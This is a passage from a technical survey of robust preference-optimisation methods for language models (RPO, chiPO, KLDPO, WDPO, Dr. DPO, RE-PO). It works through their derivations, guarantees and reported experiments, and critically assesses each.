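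Updating the critic throughout training adds computation and more settings to tune. *AAPA* avoids this by using a lightweight, fixed critic to compare the policy's responses with expert ones. But the policy can exploit a fixed critic just as it can a fixed reward model, so *Beyond SFT-to-RL* updates its critic alongside the policy.

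## RPO: an adversarial reward model that becomes an imitation loss

RPO (Regularized Preference Optimization) trains the policy against the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons reasonably well. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, call this pessimism. Pessimism discourages the policy from shifting towards responses whose reward a single fitted model would overestimate.

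Nobody could play this game directly with a large language model, but under certain conditions it reduces to DPO plus an ordinary imitation loss, so the training code doesn't need an opponent. Others had already added imitation terms to preference losses because they seemed to help, and Liu and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for doing so.

### A game over reward functions

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the class of reward functions open to the opponent, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)$ be the Bradley-Terry loss, which is low when $r$ explains the comparisons well. The policy and the opponent play

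$$\max_\pi\,\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy and $y_0$ from a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The experiments use the dataset's chosen responses as the baseline. The formula subtracts the baseline's reward because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. The weight $\eta$ (not a learning rate here) sets how much hurting the policy counts in the opponent's objective, relative to fitting the data.

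A small example from the paper illustrates the game. A prompt has three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset holds a single comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. Suppose rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the baseline is the chosen response $a$, and, for simplicity, there is no KL penalty.

A policy that always answers $c$ trails the baseline by 1 in this game, because the opponent sets the reward of $a$ to 1 and that of $c$ to 0. This does not increase the opponent's Bradley-Terry loss, since no comparison involves $c$. A policy that always answers $b$ also trails by 1. A policy that always answers $a$ matches the baseline under every reward function, so it is the best choice. The comparisons between $a$ and $b$ do restrain the opponent, since ranking $b$ above $a$ by a full point would raise its Bradley-Terry loss from 0.31 to 1.31.

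RPO's opponent can move the reward of $c$ across its whole range, however far $c$ is from anything the policy now writes, whereas SAM and latent adversarial training search only within a radius of the current parameters or hidden states. This freedom suits a defence against overoptimisation, which happens when the policy moves a long way. But nothing in the game makes the policy's behaviour stable under small changes to its parameters, so the game gives no reason to expect protection against later fine-tuning.

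### From the game to a loss

The derivation has three steps.

1. Exchange the order of play, so that the opponent picks a reward function first and the policy responds to it.
2. Solve the policy's problem. For a fixed $r$, the best policy is the one from the derivation of DPO, $\pi_r = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z_r$, and its penalised reward is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. The opponent's problem becomes

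$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-r(x,y_0)+\beta\log Z_r(x)\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)\Big\}.$$

3. Write the reward in terms of the policy, $r(x,y_0)=\beta\log\big(\pi_r(y_0\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z_r(x)$. The two $\log Z_r$ terms cancel, the reference policy contributes only a constant, and the Bradley-Terry loss turns into the DPO loss.

What remains is the RPO loss:

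$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big].$$

The second term, which comes from the subtracted baseline, is the loss developers use to train a model to imitate good answers. A reward function chosen to make the policy score below the baseline gives the baseline's responses high rewards, and the best policy for that reward function makes those responses likely. When the baseline consists of the chosen responses, the term requires no extra computation, because DPO already computes their log-probabilities.

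Liu and colleagues argue that the imitation term can change the direction of the gradient, while DPO's $\beta$ cannot. This is true for a single pair, where $\beta$ changes only the gradient's size. Over a batch, $\beta$ also changes the direction of the total gradient, because it changes how much each pair counts relative to the others.

The two losses behave quite differently on the example with three responses. The reference policy gives $a$ and $b$ equal probability, so the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$. This loss approaches its minimum as $\pi(b)$ goes to zero, however the remaining probability splits between $a$ and $c$.

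| Policy | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| One solution of DPO | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The DPO policy in the table fits the comparison perfectly but is worse than the policy it started from. DPO could also end at RPO's solution, since its loss is the same at both, and where a real training run ends depends on its path. RPO removes this ambiguity because its imitation term is lowest when $a$ has all the probability. The imitation term also counteracts the squeezing effect, in which chosen responses lose probability during DPO.

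### When the order of play matters

The first step of the derivation, exchanging the order of play, is the weakest. Moving second can give a player an advantage, and the exchange is valid only if it gives none.

Suppose two responses are possible and the opponent has just two reward functions, which fit the data equally well. One gives the responses rewards of 1 and 0, the other 0 and 1. If the policy moves first, it can guarantee an average reward of 0.5 by splitting its probability evenly. If the opponent moves first, the policy can put all its probability on the better response and get 1. Now add a third reward function, the average of the two, which gives both responses 0.5. An opponent who moves first will choose this one, and the policy will get 0.5 whatever it does, so the order no longer matters.

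Formally, the game must be convex-like in the reward, which means that for any two reward functions in the class and any weighting of them, the class contains a third that is at least as good for the opponent as the weighted average, whatever the policy. The class must also be compact, which ensures that the opponent's best choice exists.

Training needs the right policy as well as equal values. Under the averaged reward function, every policy gets 0.5, including one that always picks the first response and gets 0 under one of the other functions. The KL penalty fixes this by making the best policy under the averaged function unique. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the best policy does too.

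Linear reward models satisfy the convexity condition. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, since the average of two networks' outputs is usually not the output of another network of that size. Liu and colleagues give another valid case, in which $\mathcal{R}$ contains every function that changes at no more than some fixed rate. But that class is very large, and the guarantee gets weaker as the class grows.

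### What the guarantee promises

The main theorem (Theorem 5.3 in the paper) compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi$. Write $J$ for a policy's average true reward and $N$ for the number of preference pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\sqrt{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}+4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt N}.$$

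The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for a true reward function, and that function belongs to $\mathcal{R}$.
- All rewards lie between 0 and $R$.
- The data cover the policy $\pi$, so that $C$ is finite. $C$ is large if some reward function in the class is nearly right on the dataset's pairs but badly wrong when it compares $\pi$ with the baseline.
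- The class isn't too rich. $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every member of the class closely.

The result holds for the original game under these assumptions. Extending it to the practical loss also requires the convexity condition and the assumption that training finds the exact minimum.

The bound is valuable mainly because $C$ depends only on the policy one wants to match. If the dataset covers some good policy, RPO's policy will be nearly as good, even if the dataset covers few other responses. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it.

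The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is a serious problem because it grows from about 14 at $R=1$ to about 22,000 at $R=5$. With 60,000 pairs, near-perfect coverage ($C=1$), a modest class with $\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)=20$, and the KL term ignored, the upper bound on the policy's shortfall is 0.31 out of a possible 1 when $R=1$, and about 500 out of a possible 5 when $R=5$. The bound for $R=5$ is therefore uninformative, and would remain so until the dataset held about 600 million pairs.

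A range of 5 isn't extreme, since it means that raters would prefer the best response to the worst 99.3% of the time, which is plausible if one is a correct answer and the other is gibberish. The exponential factor arises because the preference rate levels off as the difference in reward grows. When the difference goes from 5 to 6, the rate rises only from 99.3% to 99.8%, so comparisons provide very little information about the size of large differences. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, regard this exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier work has it too. The theorem can therefore show which quantities matter and how the error shrinks with more data, but it can't certify any particular language model.

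Coverage is also hard to check. A corollary extends the guarantee to new prompts if no kind of prompt is vastly more common at test time than in training. To argue that two benchmarks meet this condition, Liu and colleagues turned prompts into vectors of 1,536 numbers, projected them onto two dimensions and plotted them. Overlap in such a plot is weak evidence, since the prompts could still differ in the other 1,534 dimensions.

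### The opponent inside the KL penalty

DPO's objective already contained an opponent of a kind. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that penalising a policy's divergence from a reference policy is equivalent to letting an opponent change the rewards. In the notation used here, with a single response to each prompt, the KL version says

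$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\min_{\Delta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta]+\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]-1\big)\Big\}.$$

The opponent subtracts $\Delta(y)$ from the reward of each response and incurs a penalty that depends on the reference policy. Its best choice is $\Delta(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, which lowers the reward most for the responses whose probability has grown by the largest factor relative to the reference policy.

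Suppose the reference policy gives one response 1% and another 99%, while the new policy gives each 50%. With $\beta=0.1$, the opponent lowers the promoted response's reward by 0.39 and raises the other's by 0.07. The policy's average reward falls by 0.16, which equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference. The identity also guarantees that, for every change $\Delta$ with $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]\le1$, the policy's average changed reward is at least its average original reward minus the KL penalty.

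This opponent's choice of penalty does not depend on the preference data. A response that raters have compared ten thousand times can lose as much reward as one they have never seen, if the policy has promoted both by the same factor. RPO ties its opponent to the data by penalising it for contradicting the comparisons. Brekelmans and colleagues tested their theory on small grid-navigation tasks, not on language models. The identity holds whether or not the resulting protection is strong enough to be useful.

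### The chi-squared challenge

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak and that adding an imitation loss does not repair it. They make both points with an example of four responses. Here it is with ten preference pairs, both of whose responses come from the reference policy:

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Mistaken reward | KL policy | Chi-squared policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
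| $a_0$ | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| $a_1$ | 5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| $a_2$ | 5% | 0 | 1 | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| $a_3$ | 40% | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | | | 0.03 | 0.36 |

The learner chooses between the two reward functions in the table, one of which is correct. There is about a 12% chance that neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears in any of the ten pairs. Both functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. The last two columns show the policies that result from this mistake when $\beta=0.1$. The KL policy puts almost all of its probability on $a_2$, which does not appear in the data, and the probability of $a_0$ drops from 50% to 6.3% although it is the best response in the data.

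The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the ratio can be as large as about $e^{R/\beta}$, which is 22,000 for $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, combines KL with the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself and keeps it below roughly $1+R/\beta$, or 11. χPO modifies the DPO loss by replacing each log-ratio $\log z$ with $z+\log z$ and clipping very large differences.

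The chi-squared divergence also has a direct connection to errors in the reward. Let $e(y)$ be the error of the learned reward on response $y$, and let $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[z\,|e|\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[z^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

The first factor is the chi-squared divergence, up to a constant, and the second is the error on the kind of responses in the data. More comparisons reduce the second factor. Limiting the chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much errors in the learned reward can harm the policy. A small KL divergence gives no such limit, since a few responses with huge ratios can make $\mathbb{E}[z^2]$ large while hardly affecting the KL.

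The table overstates χPO's advantage because it holds $\beta$ fixed. With ten pairs, raising $\beta$ to 0.6 lifts the KL policy's average reward to about 0.34, close to the chi-squared policy's 0.36. Huang and colleagues prove that as the number of comparisons grows, χPO approaches the reward of $a_0$ much faster than DPO does, even with the best $\beta$ for each. They need a more complicated construction, however, to rule out every value of $\beta$.

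An imitation loss cannot help the learner in this example. The learner has only two policies to choose from, one for each reward function, and the two agree on the probability of $a_0$ and on the probability of $a_3$. If only those two responses appear in the data, imitating the chosen ones favours neither policy. Imitating the reference policy, the version Huang and colleagues analyse, doesn't help either, because the reference gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ the same probability. Solving the original game would have given the safe answer, since a policy free to move first could play $a_0$. The reduction of that game to a loss fails because the class contains only the two reward functions and not their average.

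The counterexample rules out a general guarantee for DPO with an imitation loss, but it doesn't show that the method is useless. A language model isn't restricted to two policies, and imitation can raise the probability of $a_0$ directly, as it did for $a$ in the example with three responses. How far the counterexample applies to real networks is an open question, since their policy classes are neither convex nor limited to two policies.

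χPO has a guarantee that needs no convexity. It requires the model to be able to represent the ideal chi-squared policy, and it contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is again about 22,000 for $R=5$. The best $\beta$ also depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance. In experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge and three runs per setting:

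| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At DPO's usual settings, shown in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it still works at bad settings, which is useful when the right ones are unknown. The comparison doesn't include RPO, so only the theory supports the claim that imitation is insufficient.

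### A reward set built from the comparisons

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, make the pessimism explicit. They give each response its own interval, so that the opponent may choose any reward within $\kappa(x,y)$ of the estimate $\hat r(x,y)$. The worst case is always the lower end, $\hat r-\kappa$, whatever the policy does. The game therefore needs no exchange and has a simple solution:

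$$\pi_{\text{robust}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In principle one can apply this to a finished DPO policy without training it again.

The width of each interval comes from a graph in which responses are points and comparisons are links. If raters compared $a$ with $b$ a hundred times and $b$ with $c$ once, the formula gives widths of 0.34 for $a$ and $b$ and 0.67 for $c$, up to a common factor. With that factor set to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the correction cuts the probability of $c$ relative to $a$ to about 4% of its former value. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the true rewards lie within these intervals with high probability if comparisons link all the responses to a prompt.

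Language data rarely meet that condition, because a typical preference dataset has one pair per prompt and leaves every other possible response unconnected. Their evidence comes mainly from a grid world, where the robust policy scored 0.609 against DPO's 0.570 and broke the safety constraints 73% less often. For a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, they replaced the intervals with a score for each prompt's ambiguity. Accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 58%, with a confidence interval that includes 50%. It isn't clear that this experiment tests the theory, because a score that is the same for every response to a prompt would cancel when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

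### The Zephyr experiments and later use

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested RPO by repeating the training of Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma, two open chat models of about 7 billion parameters whose developers had used DPO. They set $\eta$ to 0.005 and kept DPO's other settings.

| Model and measure | Before preference training | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-beta, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
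| Zephyr-beta, MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Zephyr-gemma, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| Zephyr-gemma, MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

RPO does better in every row, but the margins are small. The released version of Zephyr-beta scores 13.2% on the first measure, so repeating its DPO training changed the score by 8 points, almost four times as much as adding the imitation term did. In direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for Zephyr-beta and 54% for Zephyr-gemma. Chance alone would move each figure by about 4 points.

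The chosen responses also kept a much higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO. Liu and colleagues read this as a sign of less overoptimisation. However, the added term rewards exactly this quantity, so the difference shows that the term works as intended but is little evidence about the quality of new answers. A direct test would track a gold reward as training continues, as Gao and colleagues did for reward models.

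Combining a preference loss with an imitation loss is now a common option in preference training. Meta added a likelihood term on chosen responses to DPO for its Llama 3 models in 2024, to stabilise training and preserve formatting. InternVL3, a 2025 family of models for images and text, also trains on both losses. These developers had practical reasons for using the imitation term, and their use of it does not test the theory of an adversarial reward. The clearest measured benefit is the recovery of older skills. Adding an imitation term restored much of the maths ability that Meng and colleagues' Llama model had lost under SimPO.

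### Imitating the wrong response

The imitation term trains the model to copy every chosen response, regardless of its quality. A preference label only shows that one response was judged better than another, so RPO still trains the model to write the less poor response when both are poor, and the worse one when the label is wrong.

Suppose that raters compare a good and a bad response many times and pick the bad one in 20% of cases. A model trained by imitation alone would write the bad response 20% of the time. With DPO alone, the scaled margin settles at $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ to match the 80% preference rate. With $\beta=0.1$, the unscaled margin is 13.9, so a policy that starts from equal probabilities ends up writing the bad response only about once in a million times. RPO falls in between, depending on $\eta$. At $\eta=0.005$, the value in the Zephyr experiments, the rate is almost the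 same as with DPO alone. At $\eta=1$ it rises to about 1.1%.

In practice most pairs have a single label, so no majority can correct a mistake. If the one label in the example with three responses is wrong, RPO puts all its probability on $b$, which gives a true reward of 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675. DPO would do no better, since it removes $a$ and divides the probability between $b$ and $c$ in any proportion, for a reward between 0 and 0.5. A smaller $\eta$ makes the model copy fewer errors, but it also does less to keep probability away from responses like $c$, which no rater has seen.

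## Distributionally robust DPO: the worst case over the preference data

In distributionally robust optimisation, the opponent changes the distribution of preference data, within a limit, instead of changing the reward function as in RPO. The policy trains to do well on the changed distribution too. Neither method directly protects against later fine-tuning.

Researchers use such methods to handle labels that are wrong and labels that are right for the raters but not for the people who later use the model. Papers often call resistance to either problem "robustness". But when a preference pair contradicts the rest of the data, training should ignore it if it is an error and give it more weight if it reflects the taste of a minority that will be larger among the model's users.

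### The uncertainty set

Let $z$ be one data point: a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Let $P$ be the distribution of the training data and $D$ some measure of the difference between distributions. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within radius $\rho$ of $P$, and the policy trains against the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

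where $\ell$ is the DPO loss of one pair.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) study two choices of $D$ in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. With KL divergence, the opponent can make existing pairs more or less common but can't add new ones, because the divergence would then be infinite. With the Wasserstein distance, the opponent can also alter the pairs. For example, changing one word of a response creates a new pair but adds little to the distance.

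### KL DPO

For a dataset of $n$ pairs, the opponent chooses weights $q_i$ that sum to one and maximise $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$ within the KL limit. Introducing a multiplier $\tau$ for that limit and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

A larger radius corresponds to a smaller $\tau$. Here are the weights for three pairs:

| Loss of the pair | Ordinary DPO | KL DPO, $\tau=1$ | KL DPO, $\tau=0.5$ |
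|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 19% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 33% | 70% | 91% |

The average loss rises from 0.93 under equal weights to 1.55 at $\tau=1$ and 1.87 at $\tau=0.5$. At each $\tau$, no other distribution with the same KL divergence from equal weights gives a higher average loss.

The algorithm, KLDPO, computes the losses of a batch, turns them into weights and takes a training step on the weighted loss. With the weights held fixed, this step follows the gradient of $\tau\log\big(\tfrac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\big)$, a smooth version of the maximum loss, and needs only one gradient computation. In large training runs, each processor handles too few pairs at a time for stable weights, so Xu and colleagues collect the losses from all processors before computing the weights.

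### Wasserstein DPO as a gradient penalty

The Wasserstein version does reduce, approximately, to a penalty on the gradient with respect to the inputs. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of pair $i$'s loss with respect to its input, and suppose the opponent moves that input by $\delta_i$. To first order, the loss rises by $g_i\cdot\delta_i$. The Wasserstein distance of order 2 limits the root-mean-square movement over the whole dataset to $\rho$, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the largest possible rise in the average loss is

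$$\rho\,\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i\|g_i\|^2}.$$

Xu and colleagues rely on a 2022 theorem by Rui Gao and colleagues, which shows that for a broad class of losses the approximation error shrinks as $1/n$ if the radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) is therefore a local perturbation method in data space. The loss has no gradient with respect to discrete tokens, so Xu and colleagues differentiate with respect to the embeddings, which CAPO also perturbs. CAPO gives every prompt the same radius, whereas WDPO sets one radius for the whole dataset and moves pairs further where the loss is more sensitive. For two pairs with gradients of length 1 and 7 and a radius of 0.1, the worst-case perturbation moves the first by 0.02 and the second by 0.14, which raises the average loss by 0.5.

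In practice, Xu and colleagues drop the square root and add $\rho_0\|g_i\|^2$ to each pair's loss, because averages over small batches made the original penalty noisy. They justify this with the inequality $\sqrt{x}\le x$, which holds only for $x\ge1$. The squared penalty is also the first-order worst case for an opponent who has no fixed budget but incurs a penalty of $\|\delta\|^2/(4\rho_0)$ for each movement $\delta$.

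The practical algorithm leaves out part of the original uncertainty set. In the theory, the label is part of $z$, so the opponent can change it. The algorithm instead moves embeddings, which never changes a label. But when preferences shift, people choose differently between the same two texts, so the labels do change. If the gradient penalty helps under such a shift, it probably does so indirectly, by smoothing the policy.

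### The sample-complexity result

The theorem covers log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}$. The features $\psi$ are fixed and have length at most 1, and the parameters have length at most $B$. The comparisons must also be informative about every direction in feature space, under every distribution in the uncertainty set. A number $\lambda$ measures how informative they are in the least informative direction. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the WDPO loss on $n$ pairs and $\theta^*$ minimise it on the true distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

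$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{K}{\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

with $K=|\log\sigma(-4\beta B)|$ and $\gamma=\beta^2\,\sigma(4\beta B)\,\sigma(-4\beta B)$.

The bound on the parameter error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times. KLDPO has the same rate, with a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss. These are upper bounds, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would give a faster rate.

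The constants are large. With $\beta=0.1$, $B=1$ and 40 features, $\lambda$ can be at most 0.1, and the squared error between two such parameter vectors can be at most 4. At 95% confidence, the bound then falls below 4 only after about 27 million pairs. Like RPO's bound, it can't certify a real model.

### Experiments with shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues' most direct test used GPT-2 and a classifier that scores text for emotions. The training labels came from a reward that was 10% anger and 90% fear, and the test reward moved gradually towards pure anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the mixture changed, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly stable and beat DPO under the shift. The paper reports these results only as curves.

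A second test trained Llama-3.2-1B on preference data labelled with equal mixtures of two scores from the reward model ArmoRM, such as those for truthfulness and complexity. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five ArmoRM scores used for testing, three of which were not used in training. Because ArmoRM both labelled the training data and scored the results, this shows transfer between its scores, not approval from a new group of users. The robust methods' gains on the scores used in training suggest that part of the improvement came from something more general, such as less overfitting.

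The largest experiment trained on ArmoRM's overall score and tested the models on standard benchmarks:

| Model and method | Instruction following (IFEval) | Hard maths (MATH) | Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | 48% | 8% | 35% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO | 52% | 9% | 34% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, KLDPO | 56% | 8% | 32% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 55% | 8% | 36% | 30% |
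| Llama-3.2-3B, WDPO | 62% | 6% | 36% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, KLDPO | 74% | 19% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 62% | 3% | 44% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO | 75% | 22% | 36% | 37% |

Where Xu and colleagues report several settings, the table shows the one with the best IFEval score. They didn't run WDPO on the largest model because the method needs two gradient computations per step.

KLDPO's gains on IFEval are too large to be sampling noise. But these benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so they don't measure a change in preferences. The 8-billion-parameter model also scored lower on maths after DPO than the 1-billion-parameter model did, so DPO probably damaged it. Without scores from before preference training, we can't tell whether KLDPO improved the models or just damaged them less than DPO did.

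The settings make the second explanation plausible. Xu and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$ and, for one of the 8B runs, $\tau=0.005$. At these values, two pairs with margins of 0 and 10 have losses of 0.693 and 0.644, and the first gets about 17,000 times the weight of the second. With these settings KLDPO learns from only a few pairs in each batch, which may keep the model close to where it started.

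### When the high loss comes from a wrong label

Suppose the pair with a loss of 2.0 in the three-pair example is mislabelled. With the correct label, its loss would be 0.15, and the policy would need almost no correction on it. At $\tau=1$, KLDPO gives this pair 70% of the weight and trains the policy towards the wrong label.

Worst-case weighting can hurt performance even without deliberately corrupted labels. In *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added it to LIRE, a loss that ranks several responses at once, and trained Mistral-7B. The win rate against the dataset's preferred responses fell from 72.8% to 65.0% on dialogues and from 82.5% to 70.0% on summaries. With a version of DPO for ranked lists, the same change made little difference (75.0% to 76.0% on dialogues and 53.3% to 54.0% on summaries). They attribute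 this kind of failure to a few outliers with very large losses, some of them mislabelled.

Labels alone can't show whether an unusual pair is an error. Suppose that 90% of labels favour response A over response B. If everyone prefers A and raters slip 10% of the time, the policy should always choose A. If 10% of people really prefer B, the data look the same, but a developer who expects a different mix of users may want the policy to hedge. A KL radius of 0.51 lets the opponent turn the 90–10 split into an even one. The best policy against that opponent has a margin of zero, so it ignores the majority's preference. This is reasonable protection against a large shift in taste, but it wastes good data if the 10% were slips.

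### Dr. DPO: weighting the other way

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* introduced Dr. DPO in 2024 to deal with swapped labels. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big],$$

which gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$. This is KLDPO's loss with $\tau$ replaced by $-\beta'$, so high-loss pairs lose weight. Its developers describe the reweighted distribution as the worst case. However, their formula picks the nearby distribution with the highest log-likelihood, hence the lowest loss, which makes it a best case. They illustrate it with a clean pair of loss 0.1 and a swapped pair of loss 1.0. At $\beta'=0.1$, nearly all the weight goes to the clean pair.

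These weights multiply DPO's own pair weight, which is higher for high-loss pairs. If the margin gradients are equally long, the three pairs from the earlier example contribute these shares of the total push on the policy:

| Loss of the pair | DPO | KLDPO, $\tau=1$ | Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 1% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 14% | 55% |
| 2.0 | 59% | 85% | 26% |

At $\beta'=1$, the push in Dr. DPO is proportional to $\sigma(\beta M)\,\sigma(-\beta M)$. It is strongest for pairs the policy is undecided about and fades when the policy firmly disagrees with the label, even if the label is correct and the pair is just difficult.

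Dr. DPO also relies on the policy learning mostly correct preferences first. At the start of DPO training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every pair has a loss of 0.69 and the same weight. If errors are scattered, the policy soon learns the majority pattern, and the mislabelled pairs then have higher losses and get less weight. But if most raters share a bias, say towards longer answers, the policy learns that bias and Dr. DPO gives less weight to the pairs that contradict it.

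The main experiments used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, with randomly swapped labels:

| Labels swapped | Accuracy on test pairs, DPO | Accuracy on test pairs, Dr. DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 58.8% | 49.0% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO was also more accurate with 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels swapped. The win rates, which come from GPT-4 comparing the model's answers with the dataset's chosen ones, are harder to interpret. Dr. DPO won more often when 40% of the training labels were swapped than when none were, even though its accuracy was 7 points lower. Either the win rates are very noisy or they depend on something that the labels don't measure.

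The same work distinguishes swapped labels from low-quality text, which it calls pointwise noise. A smaller $\beta$ worked better when the reference policy had been trained on low-quality responses. On film reviews, $\beta = 0.01$ beat $\beta = 0.1$ when all the added text was low-quality, presumably because a smaller $\beta$ ties the policy less closely to a poor reference. Lowering $\beta$ did not repair the damage from swapped labels.

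### Estimating which labels are reliable

*RE-PO*, published at ICLR 2026, models the errors explicitly. Each annotator $k$ has a reliability $\eta_k$, the probability that a label from that person is correct. If $p$ is the policy's current probability that the labelled winner is really better ($\sigma(\beta M)$ for DPO), Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label is correct:

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k+(1-p)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

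Training alternates between two steps, a scheme known as expectation-maximisation:

1. Compute $w$ for each pair in the batch from the current policy and reliabilities.
2. Take a training step on $-w\log p-(1-w)\log(1-p)$, and move each annotator's reliability towards the average $w$ of that person's labels.

Suppose that the policy gives two labels the same probability, $p=0.2$, but one comes from an annotator with reliability 0.95 and the other from one with reliability 0.6. Their values of $w$ are 0.83 and 0.27. Each label's push on the policy is proportional to $w-p$, so the first label's push is more than eight times as large. Annotator reliability helps to separate difficult pairs from mislabelled ones, and a loss based on the margin alone can't use it.

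The RE-PO paper says that when a label is noisy, the training direction flips towards the true preference. This can't happen when $w$ is recomputed for every batch, as in the paper's algorithm, and $\eta_k$ is above one half, because $w$ is then always larger than $p$. Instead, the push towards the given label weakens as the policy becomes more confident that the label is wrong.

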